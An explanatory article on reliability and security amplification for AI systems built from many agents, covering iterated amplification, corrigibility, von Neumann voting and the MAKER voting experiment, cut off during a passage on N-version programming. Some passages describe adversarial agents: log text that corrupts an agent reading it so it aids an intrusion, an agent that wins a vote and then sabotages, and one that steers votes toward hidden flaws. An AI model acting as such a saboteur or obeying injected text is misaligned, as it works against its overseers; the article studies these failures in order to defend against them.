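# Reliability and security amplification: protecting an AI system built from many agents against a few corrupted ones

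## How an amplified AI system is built and how one bad step can spoil it

Reliability amplification and security amplification are two proposed ways to protect an AI system made of many cooperating agents from the few that go wrong. An agent here is a program, now usually a language model, that takes in a message and returns an answer or an action. Reliability amplification aims to combine copies of an agent so that the group is less likely to fail on a given input than a single copy is. Security amplification aims to combine copies so that it is harder to find inputs that make the group behave badly than inputs that make a single copy behave badly.

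Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that try to do what the people they serve want), proposed reliability amplification and security amplification in 2016 as parts of a larger plan, and they make little sense without it. The plan addresses a dilemma that *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) describes at length. An AI that learns to imitate a person is comparatively safe, but it will not be much more capable than that person. An AI that learns to maximise some measured result may become far more capable, but the measure is only a stand-in for what people care about, and a strong enough optimiser may do terrible things that score well. Christiano proposes building a strong system from many calls to a weak agent that people already have reason to trust.

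### The loop

In Cotra's example of a personal assistant, a human, H, trains a first model, A[0], to write emails, read instructions and schedule meetings roughly as H would. A[0] knows nothing that H does not know, but it runs faster, and H can run many copies of it at once. H can therefore take on a harder job by dividing it among the copies. One copy works out when the client's team should meet, another balances the client's budget, a third orders lunch, and H combines the results. Amplification means organising many calls to an agent into a slower system that can do more than a single call can. Each call is a subcomputation.

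The group is too slow and expensive to use for everything, so the next step is distillation. H trains a new model, A[1], to produce quickly what the whole group would have produced. H then works with copies of A[1], a new model called A[2] learns from that group, and the process repeats. Cotra writes each round as A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)). The overseer is whoever supplies the judgments the model learns from. At first this is H alone, and later it is H with many assistants, which is how the overseer can remain more capable than the model it trains.

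Distillation is less speculative than amplification. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* describes it as current practice and says that training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs cheaply reproduces most or all of the stronger model's performance.

Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a search procedure uses the network many times to look ahead and find better ones, and the network then learns to predict what the search will choose. But Go has an outside score, and a program that has learned a bad habit will lose games. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, stress that their version has no such score. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the human splits questions and combines the replies. If a bad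 step gets through that process, no later step is guaranteed to expose it.

Their paper also describes the first working version of the loop. The model, X, starts out answering at random. H receives a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions, and writes a final answer. A second model learns from these transcripts to imitate H, which saves H's time, and X learns from the answers that the second model and X produce together. Early on, X's subanswers are useless, so H can answer only the questions that are easy enough to answer without help. X learns to answer those, H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder ones, and the range of questions X can answer grows.

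Experiments tested this loop on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. X did nearly as well as a model trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm for each problem, while direct training took tens of millions of examples. These results are good evidence that the loop can remain stable. The paper states plainly that the experiments do not test whether people can split up real problems in this way.

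### A human consulting copies of himself

The loop is meant to approximate an ideal that Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, H answers a question with the help of a machine that replies exactly as H would if H had the machine. Each subquestion H types in therefore goes, in effect, to a copy of H with another such machine. The result is a tree of copies of H, with the original question at the top and tiny questions at the bottom.

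The tree works only if the questions get smaller at each level. A person who passes on his question unchanged starts an endless chain of copies, none of whom does any work. If he wants to prove a theorem, he might instead ask his copies to prove three lemmas, and the copy who receives the first lemma may split it again. Eventually a copy receives a statement he can prove directly, and the copies pass their proofs back up the tree.

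Nobody can build HCH, because it requires an unlimited number of perfect copies of a person, but it describes what the trained model is supposed to approximate. That target grows quickly with each round of training. Suppose the first assistant is useless and H consults two assistants in every round. The first trained model then stands in for one person, the second for three, the third for seven, and the nth for 2ⁿ − 1, which is about a million people after twenty rounds.

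### Why every round has to stay corrigible

A corrigible agent honestly tries to help the person it serves and leaves that person able to correct or stop it. People often use the word for something narrower, such as not resisting an off-switch. Christiano uses the broader sense in *Corrigibility* (2017), where he says he wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, keep him informed, help him clarify his preferences, and leave him in effective control of his resources.

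The plan depends on this property because H soon can no longer check the work. By the tenth round, H is assembling answers to questions he could not have answered alone, and he relies on the assistants having tried to answer them honestly. The argument for relying on them is like a proof by induction. If the assistants in one round are corrigible, the group they form is corrigible, and distillation copies the group faithfully, then the next assistants are corrigible too. Cotra therefore lists two separate conditions, that amplification preserves alignment and that distillation preserves it. If either condition fails in any round, the failure carries into every later round.

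Christiano thinks an amplified system is less fragile than it sounds because corrigibility repairs itself. An assistant with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants can still work out that the overseer would like the error corrected, and will help correct it. He compares such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small stumbles matter little, rather than on a balance beam. If he is right, failures are also easier to reason about, because one can count the individual calls that went bad without having to track slow drift in a system's values.

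Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the concept of corrigibility to the field: an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways once it thinks the same principle through at a higher level. Christiano answers that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a rule it re-examines. He calls this argument informal, and it is hard to see what would settle the dispute in advance. He also concedes that learned corrigibility can fail as anything learned can, and that it offers no protection against its own failures. It helps correct mistakes made by a call that is still trying to help, but if a call stops trying to help at all, the rest of the system has to cope with it.

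### Chance failures and attacks

A tired cashier gives a customer the wrong change. Another cashier would probably have counted correctly, so a second count is a good remedy. Now suppose a caller pretends to be from head office and persuades the cashier to empty the till into an envelope for a courier. If every cashier had the same training, the caller could fool the next one in the same way.

The wrong change is a chance failure. The telephone call is an attack, which in the literature on amplification means an input that makes an otherwise corrigible agent behave badly with high probability. Christiano gives an example of each. He imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed. Other copies of him would be having an ordinary day, so they could outvote him. But if a clever argument persuaded him to sabotage the group, the same argument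 would persuade ten copies of him to do so too.

An odd turn of phrase that no one planned can act as an attack if the agent reliably goes wrong on it. Training can also turn up attacks without an attacker, because a model trained to win its overseer's approval is in effect searching for whatever gets approval, and some of what it finds may be blind spots in the overseer.

An average failure rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same questions. An agent that fails at random on 1% of attempts and one that always fails on the same 1% of questions both score 99% on a test. Two copies of the first agent will both fail on a question about once in ten thousand times, while two copies of the second will both fail once in a hundred times, as often as one copy alone. Real agents lie somewhere between the two, so how much a second copy helps depends on how often the copies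 fail on the same questions. Christiano therefore needs two remedies. He has several copies deliberate and vote to guard against chance failures. Voting is useless against attacks because the copies all give the same wrong answer, so he also tries to restrict how much of the input any copy sees.

### How a bad step spreads

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, uses the example of defending a computer network. A person splits the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. People keep splitting these parts until they reach a question as small as whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

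Suppose the agent with that small question says "no" when the answer is "yes". The agent above it has asked about many lines without looking at any itself, so it reports that the server is clean. The agent at the top reads that the servers are clean and moves on to the routers. The higher agents reason correctly from what they receive, but the top answer is still wrong. The error also looks more credible at each level because it arrives as part of a careful summary.

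A worse case is possible, because an intruder can often influence what a server writes in its log. The suspicious line might contain text that corrupts the agent that reads it, so that the agent now tries to help the break-in succeed. Its reply can pass on the same text, or a better version aimed at the agent above. If that agent is corrupted too, it can send misleading questions to the helpers below it. The agent at the bottom has become a malign subcomputation, a part of the system that works against the system's purpose rather than merely failing to serve it. It can be more harmful than an honest mistake, which occurs at random and may do no damage, because it can choose the answer that does the most damage while raising the least suspicion.

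Distillation is a third way for one bad step to spoil the system. Until the new model is trained, a fault affects only particular calls. If the group's bad answers are among the examples that the new model imitates, the model will tend to repeat the fault, and so will every copy of it in the next round.

### How failure grows with the number of calls

Let each call fail with probability ε, independently of the others, and suppose that one failure is enough to ruin the result. All n calls come out well with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the whole fails with probability

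1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ,

which is close to nε as long as nε is small. The French AI safety centre CeSIA works through Christiano's simplest case in its teaching material: ten calls that each fail 1% of the time give a whole that fails 9.6% of the time. The formula gives the following for larger systems.

| Calls | Each fails 1 time in 100 | Each fails 1 time in a million | Each fails 1 time in 100 million |
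|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1% |

Repeating the process makes this problem worse, because each round is built from the output of the previous one. If distillation copies the group's 9.6% failure rate into the new model, a system that makes ten calls to that model fails 63% of the time, and after one more round the system almost always fails. Starting with a much more reliable agent only delays this. With ten calls per round, a failure rate of one in a million reaches 1% after four rounds and 63% after six.

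The formula assumes that any one failure is fatal and that failures are independent, and both assumptions are open to challenge. One failure is not always fatal, because an overseer will notice some bad answers. But catching nine in ten only divides ε by ten, and making ten times as many calls cancels that gain. If all the calls tended to fail on the same occasions, the whole system would fail little more often than a single call, and the table would be far too pessimistic. But a second copy would then be no use as a check, because it would tend to fail whenever the first did.

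Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this growth in their toy problems. In one, the task was to find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items has run, say, forty times. The algorithm standing in for the human asks where the item is after twenty shuffles, then asks where an item in that position goes after twenty more. If the first answer is wrong, the second question is about the wrong item. The group's accuracy at each level of splitting was slightly below the model's accuracy one level down, because several subanswers had to be right at once. The trained model was in turn always less accurate than the group it imitated.

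The losses stayed small, but the conditions were favorable. Every question had a single correct answer, the simplest lookups always returned the truth, the algorithm could return a question mark when the subanswers did not fit together, and no part of the system was working against the rest. Without those advantages, a system that makes a million calls needs agents that fail about once in a hundred million calls to keep its overall failure rate to 1%.

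## Voting among three copies: Christiano's reliability amplification

Engineers faced the problem of growing error in early computers, which contained thousands of vacuum tubes. Any tube could misfire, and a long calculation used each one many times. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) showed how to build a dependable machine from such parts. The simplest method in the lectures is still the starting point for correcting chance failures by voting.

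The method uses a component with three input lines, which passes on whatever signal at least two of them carry. Suppose that all three lines should carry the same signal and that each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Two or more are then wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. If η is 1%, this comes to about 0.03%. The voting component can misfire too, with probability ε, so its output is wrong with probability at most

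ε + 3η².

If the three lines are not copies of one signal, a single wrong line may make the output wrong. The bound is then ε + 3η, so error grows at every step.

Repeated voting can't make the machine more reliable than the component that computes the final majority. In von Neumann's calculation, if components misfire 8% of the time, voting holds the error rate at about 10%. If they misfire more than one time in six, the error rate drifts towards 50%. His full proof covers any network, not just the most favorable wiring, and requires components that fail less than 0.73% of the time.

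The machine has to triple in size for each step in the calculation, so a calculation 160 steps deep would take about 3¹⁶⁰ components, which von Neumann noted was more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe. He therefore worked out a method that needs fewer components. It carries every signal on a thick bundle of lines and shuffles the lines between stages. The shuffling matters because lines that branch from the same source share its errors, and a vote among them can't correct those errors. For a machine of 2,500 tubes to run eight hours between errors, each bundle needed about 14,000 lines. Making the bundles a quarter thicker made the machine 1,600 times more reliable.

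### What Christiano asks for

In October 2016 Christiano posed the same problem for agents, asking whether copies of an agent that usually behaves well can be combined into a slower agent that behaves well much more reliably.

His definition starts from a policy, meaning a complete rule for how an agent responds to whatever it observes. A benign policy is one that behaves well on every input. The agent to be improved is a distribution over policies, A, from which one can draw as many times as one likes. A is ε-close to benign if there is some distribution B, containing only benign policies, whose total variation distance from A is at most ε. The total variation distance between A and B is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event E:

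d(A, B) = max |A(E) − B(E)|, taken over all events E.

For example, a bag might hold 99 benign programs and one saboteur. Replacing the saboteur with another benign program gives a second bag that is entirely benign. The probability of drawing a saboteur is 1% from the first bag and zero from the second, and no other event's probability differs by more than 0.01, so the first bag is 0.01-close to benign.

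Christiano interprets the definition to mean that a draw from A produces a good policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. He assumes the bad policies are adversarial because the definition doesn't limit how bad they can be. The task is to build a new distribution, A⁺, that is δ-close to benign for some δ much smaller than ε. A⁺ may use many draws from A but must respond within a time limit, such as a day. It must also be about as capable as A, which rules out an agent that stays reliable by refusing every request.

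The probability in this definition is over which policy is drawn, not which question is asked. A reader on the forum LessWrong remarked that three identical agents could not be usefully combined. Christiano agreed that the scheme relies on independence and pointed to the requirement that a benign policy be benign on all inputs. Security amplification deals with policies that behave well on most inputs but fail on a few.

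### Three agents and an approval vote

Christiano draws three agents from A to make a single decision. They talk for a while, and then each proposes an action. All three vote by approval, and each may endorse as many proposals as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and ties are broken at random.

| Bad agents among the three | Probability | If ε is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − ε)³ | 97.03% |
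| One | 3ε(1 − ε)² | 2.94% |
| Two or three | 3ε² − 2ε³ | 0.03% |

With no bad agents, every proposal is good and the group does well. With two or three, the scheme has no defence, but this is rare enough that Christiano is willing to accept it. Whether the scheme improves reliability therefore depends on the middle row, where one agent is bad. If the group picked a proposal at random in that case, the bad proposal would win a third of the time. A third of 3ε is ε, so three agents would be no safer than one.

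The good agents therefore have to recognise each other, or recognise good actions, better than chance. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 are good and each approves both of their proposals, while agent 3 approves only its own bad one. If neither good agent approves the bad proposal, it gets one approval to the good proposals' two each, and loses. If one good agent is fooled into approving it, all three proposals tie at two, and the bad one wins a third of the time. If both are fooled, it wins outright.

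Suppose each good agent is fooled one time in ten, independently of the other. The bad proposal then wins about 7% of the votes in which there is one bad agent. If each agent fails 1% of the time, the group fails about 0.24% of the time, which is a useful improvement but still far above the 0.03% that perfect recognition would give. If each good agent is fooled more than about 41% of the time, the vote does worse than a random pick. If the good agents are fooled one time in ten but always on the same occasions, the group fails about 0.32% of the time.

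Christiano hopes that repetition can build up any real advantage over chance. Three groups of three can deliberate and vote, with each group acting as a single agent, and then three groups of nine can do the same.

Voting theory offers some support. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, concerns voters who choose between two options and are each more likely to be right than wrong. If they err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) describes later extensions of the theorem to approval voting, which assume that voters are more likely to approve the correct option than any incorrect one. Christiano needs his good agents to meet a similar condition. Karge and Rudolph (2022) prove a version that tolerates incompetent and even malicious voters, and work out how many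 agents a given guarantee requires.

These theorems give their strongest guarantees for large groups, but Christiano's group has only three members. Karge and Rudolph show that the part of Condorcet's result that doesn't require a very large group can fail in their setting. The theorems also assume that one of the options is correct, whereas Christiano's agents have to come up with the options themselves.

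### Decisions in sequence

Most useful work takes more than one decision, and holding a separate vote at each step is not enough. Suppose three agents have to write a large program. Each forms its own plan for the whole design and proposes a first file to write. All three plans may be good, but the first file of one is useless for the others. Once the group has voted for agent 1's file, only agent 1 knows the plan for the rest of the program.

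From then on the group depends on a single agent. If agent 1 makes a mistake at the fortieth step, the other two can't take over, and they may not be able to recognize the mistake. An adversarial agent can exploit this by proposing an excellent plan, winning the first vote honestly, and sabotaging the task only when nobody else can follow what it is doing.

Christiano's remedy is to require that, for any private state one agent could build up (its plan, its reasons, its sense of what comes next), the group can build a shared version that serves the same purpose. If one agent fails, the others can then carry on from the shared state. He would also accept a weaker requirement, that any two agents can build such a state together, as long as the third can judge between them if they later disagree.

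Ordinary unreliable computers have a similar need. Gács (1986) points out that information held in such a machine decays and that the machine must actively maintain it. Von Neumann gives the example of a memory component that stores one bit by firing on either even or odd beats. If it misses a beat, it switches to the other pattern and keeps the wrong value until it makes another mistake. Restoring a bit is fairly simple, because there are only two values and a majority of the lines still carries the right one. A large program has many possible plans, and Christiano does not describe a procedure for agreeing on one. He states the property the agents would need, and whether they have it depends on the task. Three agents can probably share a proof by writing it down, but it is harder to see how they would share an intuition about which of two unfinished designs is more promising.

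### Why this is harder than computing an answer three times

Christiano lists several ways his problem is worse than von Neumann's, and he says that the problem as he first states it would be impossible to solve if fully formalized.

A calculation has one right answer, so copies that get it right will agree. But copies asked for a plan or an essay can all do well and still produce different things. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, and an agent that picks among the hundred at random, so it fails 1% of the time. No voting scheme will lower that failure rate unless the copies that gave good answers can come to agree with one another.

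Waiting until two copies give the same answer would not help either. Each of the hundred answers is equally likely, so 1% of the matches would be on the bad one. A thousand copies would give each answer about ten times, so counting them would not reveal which one is bad. Somebody has to judge the answers themselves, which is why the agents deliberate before they vote.

Deliberation favors whoever is best at it. In Christiano's example, two well-meaning humans deliberate with a malicious superintelligence, which would probably get its way even though the humans could outvote it. He thinks any scheme of this kind needs agents of roughly equal ability.

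A bad agent can do damage even when its own proposal can't win. Agent 3 can approve agent 1's proposal as well as its own, so that agent 1's proposal beats agent 2's by three approvals to two. This makes little difference if the good agents understand their own proposals as well as agent 3 does, since they can favor the better one themselves. But suppose each good proposal has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw that only agent 3 is clever enough to notice. A random choice between the two would pick a flawed proposal 2% of the time. Agent 3 can raise that to almost 4% by backing the flawed one whenever there is one, and the good agents can't correct for this because they don't know what to look for.

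There is some reason to expect balance in practice, since all three agents come from the same training process and one that goes wrong by chance would usually be about as clever as the other two. But the definition does not guarantee this, because it allows the bad fraction to be anything.

Voting also takes up the copies' time. Running a calculation three times doesn't add to each copy's work, but an agent in Christiano's group has to argue, criticise the others' proposals and answer their criticisms as well as work out an action of its own. With a fixed limit of a day, it has less time to think about the task, so the group's decision may be safer but otherwise worse. Christiano says it is not clear whether this loss can be offset.

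Christiano added the approval vote to ALBA, his early implementation of the amplification plan, where it runs just before the step that divides a task among copies. He recorded the change by moving an item on the project's list of problems from "FIXME: will fail" to "TODO: needs improvement".

### Whether the gains outrun the losses

Capability amplification, which divides a hard task among many calls, makes the system more capable but less reliable, and reliability amplification does the reverse. The plan works only if some combination of the two makes the system both more capable and more reliable.

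Take the best case as an illustration. The good agents always recognise a bad proposal, so a vote cuts the error from ε to about 3ε². The system then combines ten calls, which multiplies the error by about ten. One round of voting and combining turns ε into

10 × 3ε² = 30ε².

If an agent starts with a failure probability of 0.01, the system's failure probability falls to 0.003 after one round, 0.00027 after two and 0.000002 after three. If the agent starts at 0.05, it rises to 0.075 and then 0.17. Each round makes the system more reliable if the starting probability is below one in thirty, and less reliable if it is above.

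The order of the steps matters. If the system combines ten calls before its first vote, the error after one round is 3 × (10ε)², or 300ε², and the dividing line falls to one failure in three hundred. The agent that failed 1% of the time, and improved rapidly when the vote came first, now fails 3% of the time after one round and 27% after two.

Squaring the error can also offset the increase in error from restoring the lost capability. Suppose it takes three rounds of combining to restore the capability lost in one vote. Those rounds multiply the error by a thousand, so the whole cycle gives an error of 3,000ε², which is lower than ε for any agent that fails less than once in three thousand calls. Christiano's general argument has the same form. The rounds needed to restore the capability multiply the error by some fixed amount, and for a small enough ε the squaring more than offsets that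 increase.

But he considers squaring the best case and expects a smaller improvement, because real agents will sometimes miss a bad proposal. In the earlier illustration, where each good agent was fooled one time in ten, the bad proposal won 7% of the votes with one bad agent. For small ε, the group's error is then about 0.21ε, so voting cuts the error by nearly five times however small ε becomes. If a vote cuts the error fivefold and the next step raises it tenfold, the error doubles each round, and no starting error rate is low enough to be safe. For example, an agent that fails once in a million calls passes a 1% failure rate after fourteen rounds.

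The remedy is to vote more often. Two layers of voting cut the error 25-fold, which outweighs the tenfold growth, but they use nine agents in place of three and cost twice as much capability. Whether that is worth it depends on the exchange rate between the two, and Christiano's condition compares the rates directly. Let a vote divide the error by R and lower capability by Δ. Let a round of capability amplification multiply the error by R′ and raise capability by Δ′. The plan can work if

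Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

With base-ten logarithms, the left side is the capability gained for each tenfold increase in error, and the right side is the capability given up for each tenfold reduction in error. The logarithms are there because errors multiply from step to step, while changes in capability add.

Suppose that combining ten calls adds three units of capability and that each vote removes one. If a vote cuts the error by a factor of five, it takes about 1.4 votes on average to undo the tenfold rise in error, so each round still gains about 1.6 units. If a vote cuts the error by a factor of only 1.5 (R = 1.5), it takes about 5.7 votes, and the system ends each round less capable than it began, even though each vote still reduces the error.

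Christiano called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". He gave no measurements of the four quantities, and it is not obvious what scale to measure capability on. In *Capability amplification* (2019), a companion post, he judged that capability amplification looked less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined, so the left side of the condition is as uncertain as the right. He also noted that the reliability of the human and of the training method sets a lower limit on the error, much as von Neumann's last component does.

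A way to combine calls that never lowers reliability would avoid the trade-off. Christiano points out that finding one would be strictly harder than reliability amplification, and he prefers to split the problem in two. He considers reliability amplification necessary for a system trained by imitation, although training by reward may already reduce the effect of an overseer's occasional errors. He writes that if reliability amplification does not work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

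### Where a chance failure would come from

This arithmetic assumes that a bad agent turns up with some small probability, whatever the question. A commenter on LessWrong asked why that should be true. The scheme makes things worse on questions that an agent usually gets wrong. If an agent gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of three independent copies will give it about 65% of the time. So, the commenter reasoned, reliability amplification must be meant to reduce a chance of failure that does not depend on the question, namely the chance that an agent stops being corrigible. But an agent would presumably stop being corrigible in response to something it has read. And if the plan begins with inputs too small to ever have this effect, and then preserves corrigibility from round to round, it is hard to see why any probability of failure remains.

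Christiano gives a partial answer in a later piece, *Universality and security amplification*. He returns to the person who, one day in a million, wants to watch the world burn, and says that an ensemble might reduce this to one day in a billion. The formula gives a much larger reduction, to about three days in a trillion, for perfect voting among three independent copies. The example does illustrate a failure that doesn't depend on the input, since people have moods and lapses that have little to do with the question in front of them.

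The equivalent in a trained model is less clear, and another of Christiano's remarks adds to the difficulty. In an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he argued that unalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens" but results from specific optimization pressures in a system. Such pressure during training would affect the trained model itself, and therefore every copy of it, so the three copies would either all be good or all be bad.

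Voting does help against some chance failures. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question well on one attempt and badly on the next. Good attempts can then outvote bad ones, at least when the mistakes are unintentional, and experimenters can measure how often the attempts fail together. Training is also partly random, and one training run in a hundred might produce a model with bad aims. Outvoting that model would require training three models separately, because three copies of a single model come from the same training run and share the same aims.

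The objection doesn't change the mathematics, but it limits the cases the mathematics applies to. Von Neumann acknowledged a similar problem with his own components, calling it unrealistic to assume that their chance of failure stays constant regardless of earlier inputs. A component might well fail more often on one combination of signals than on another, and he left that harder problem unsolved. When one input misleads every copy of an agent, the failure is also hard to notice. *Scaling sameness*, from Gradient Institute, describes how anyone monitoring the outputs sees only that several agents checked the work and agreed.

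## A million steps without an error: the MAKER experiment

Christiano proposed his three-agent vote without measuring how well it would work. Nine years later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler kind of voting on a very long task. The paper's system, MAKER, solved a puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves and made no mistakes. For each move, several copies of a small language model answered the same question without deliberating or judging one another's proposals, and MAKER counted the matching answers.

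### One move per call

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which for 20 disks is just over a million. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement from Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, cites an Apple study in which the reasoning models of the time failed completely beyond eight disks, or 255 moves.

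In MAKER, each call to the model produces one move. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no record of earlier moves. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The call returns a move and the resulting position, and MAKER copies both into the prompt for the next step, so a mistake in either would affect every later step.

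Meyerson and colleagues give two reasons for making the steps so small. A language model becomes less reliable as the text it has to read gets longer, so an agent with one move to make and little to read should do better than an agent halfway through a long solution. Small steps also make voting practical, because two copies that each write out a thousand moves will rarely produce the same thousand, and most of their votes will match no other vote. By the paper's cost formula, if a model gets 99% of single moves right, asking for 100 moves per call would about double the cost of a reliable run, and asking for 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000.

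Before the full run, the team measured how often various models made mistakes on a random sample of steps. Small models did about as well as advanced reasoning models, and the error rate did not rise noticeably with the number of disks. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors, but the team chose gpt-4.1-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, because it would save thousands of dollars over the other proprietary models. The team estimated that an open model, gpt-oss-20B, would cost even less, but its hosting service was less dependable.

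About one in a thousand answers of ordinary length was wrong. At that rate, one copy working alone would make about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle.

### Voting until one answer leads by k

At each step, MAKER keeps asking for answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. To see how reliable this is, suppose there are only two candidate answers and each vote independently goes to the right one with probability p.

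Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. If it contains n wrong votes, it must contain n + k right ones, so its probability is pⁿ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ. Now change every right vote in it to a wrong one and every wrong vote to a right one. The wrong answer wins this second sequence, which has probability pⁿ(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is more probable than the second by a factor of

(p / (1 − p))ᵏ.

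The number n has dropped out, so the factor is the same for every such pair of sequences, and the right answer's total chance of winning exceeds the wrong answer's by the same factor. One of the two must eventually win, so the two chances add up to one. The right answer therefore wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is 0.99, then (1 − p)/p is 1/99. With k = 2, a vote goes wrong about once in 9,800 steps, or about 107 times over the whole puzzle. With k = 3, it goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, and the chance of a perfect run is about 34%. With k = 4, it goes wrong once in 96 million steps, and that chance rises to about 99%. Raising k by one allows a task about 99 times longer at the same risk, so the k required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

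The higher lead adds few calls because MAKER collects extra votes only when the copies disagree. With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the first three votes are unanimous 97% of the time, and the average step takes 3.06 votes. A fixed majority vote among three copies, the group size in Christiano's scheme, uses almost as many calls but would make about 310 errors over the same puzzle.

MAKER used k = 3, the smallest lead that gave at least a 95% chance of a perfect run at the measured error rate. The formula gives k = 3 for any error rate between about 0.02% and 0.36%. At an error rate of 0.1%, k = 3 gives a 99.9% chance of success if the errors are independent.

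### Discarding suspicious answers

Before counting the votes, MAKER discards any answer that runs past 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or does not follow the required format, and asks for another. The paper calls this red-flagging.

One of the long answers in the paper shows why the first rule is needed. The model missed that disk 2 was under disk 1 and could not move, so it found three legal moves when, according to the instructions, there should have been only one. It kept rechecking the rules and its reading of the disk order until it reached the 2,048-token limit. The error rate rose to around 10% once answers passed about 700 tokens.

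So few answers were this long that discarding them hardly changed the overall error rate. It helped more on steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, the whole run should have contained at most one or two such steps. An earlier version of the software, which allowed long answers and tried to repair bad formatting, would have let through many more. The strict filter removed some of these shared errors.

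Part of the filter is an ordinary program that rejects any position in which one of the 20 disks is missing or appears twice, even if the copies agree on it. Such a check is easy to write for a puzzle with exact rules.

### The step that needed eighteen votes

The run finished without an error. Most steps needed only three votes, and the number of steps still undecided then fell exponentially with each further vote, as the theory predicts. But a few steps took more than five votes, and step 10,241 took eighteen.

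At that step, the third peg held eleven disks, which the prompt listed from bottom to top as 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. The right move was to put disk 2 on the middle peg. Many copies mistook 14, the first number in the list, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder than the rest.

MAKER stops voting on a step as soon as one answer leads by three, so the right answer at step 10,241 must have received eight, nine or ten of the eighteen votes split among three candidates. If every vote had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the probability of a contest this close anywhere in the run would be less than one in a trillion. Step 10,241 evidently had a much higher error rate, close to one half.

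The wrong votes were also split between two candidates. Both moved disk 13 to the third peg, but when writing down the resulting position, one put disk 13 at the start of the list and the other put it at the end. MAKER counts only exact matches, so it counted them separately. If it had counted the moves alone, the right answer would not yet have had a lead of three after eighteen votes, and it might have been behind. The team later collected more votes, which confirmed that the right answer's lead over each of the others kept growing.

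If one step had been slightly less reliable, the run would have failed. Suppose that each copy gets a certain step right only 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Then (1 − p)/p is 1.5, and the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + 1.5ᵏ). That is 40% for a single vote, 23% for k = 3 and less than 2% for k = 10. A larger k makes the result worse because it favors the more common answer, which here is the wrong one.

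A perfect run requires every step to be right, so its chance of success can't exceed the chance of getting this one step right. No choice of k can raise that chance above 40%, and the small values of k that work best for this step are too small for the million others. The table gives the chance of a perfect run when every step is 99% reliable, and when a single step is less reliable than the rest.

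| Lead required (k) | Every step 99% | One step 55% | One step 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 22% | 8% |
| 4 | 99% | 68% | 16% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 73% | 12% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 88% | 2% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 98% | 0.03% |

The formula makes the pessimistic assumption that all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If they are split among several answers, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as no single wrong answer is more common. With enough votes, the winner will be the answer the copies are most likely to give, so a step is safe only if that answer is right.

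If only one step were bad, testing in advance would probably miss it. Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. This is good evidence that most of the model's errors were not concentrated on a few steps. But the sample covered less than 1% of the puzzle, so it had about a 99% chance of missing any particular step.

NASA researchers ran into the same difficulty with software that lives depend on. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that when programs have to be extremely reliable, experiments can't establish that separately written ones fail independently. They also think the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

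### Programs written by different people

If copies of one program share its faults, an obvious remedy is to have several teams write their own versions from the same specification, run the versions side by side, and treat the majority output as correct. Engineers call this N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and explains that cost confined it mostly to safety-critical systems. Language models have now made programs so cheap to write that people are trying it again.

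The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

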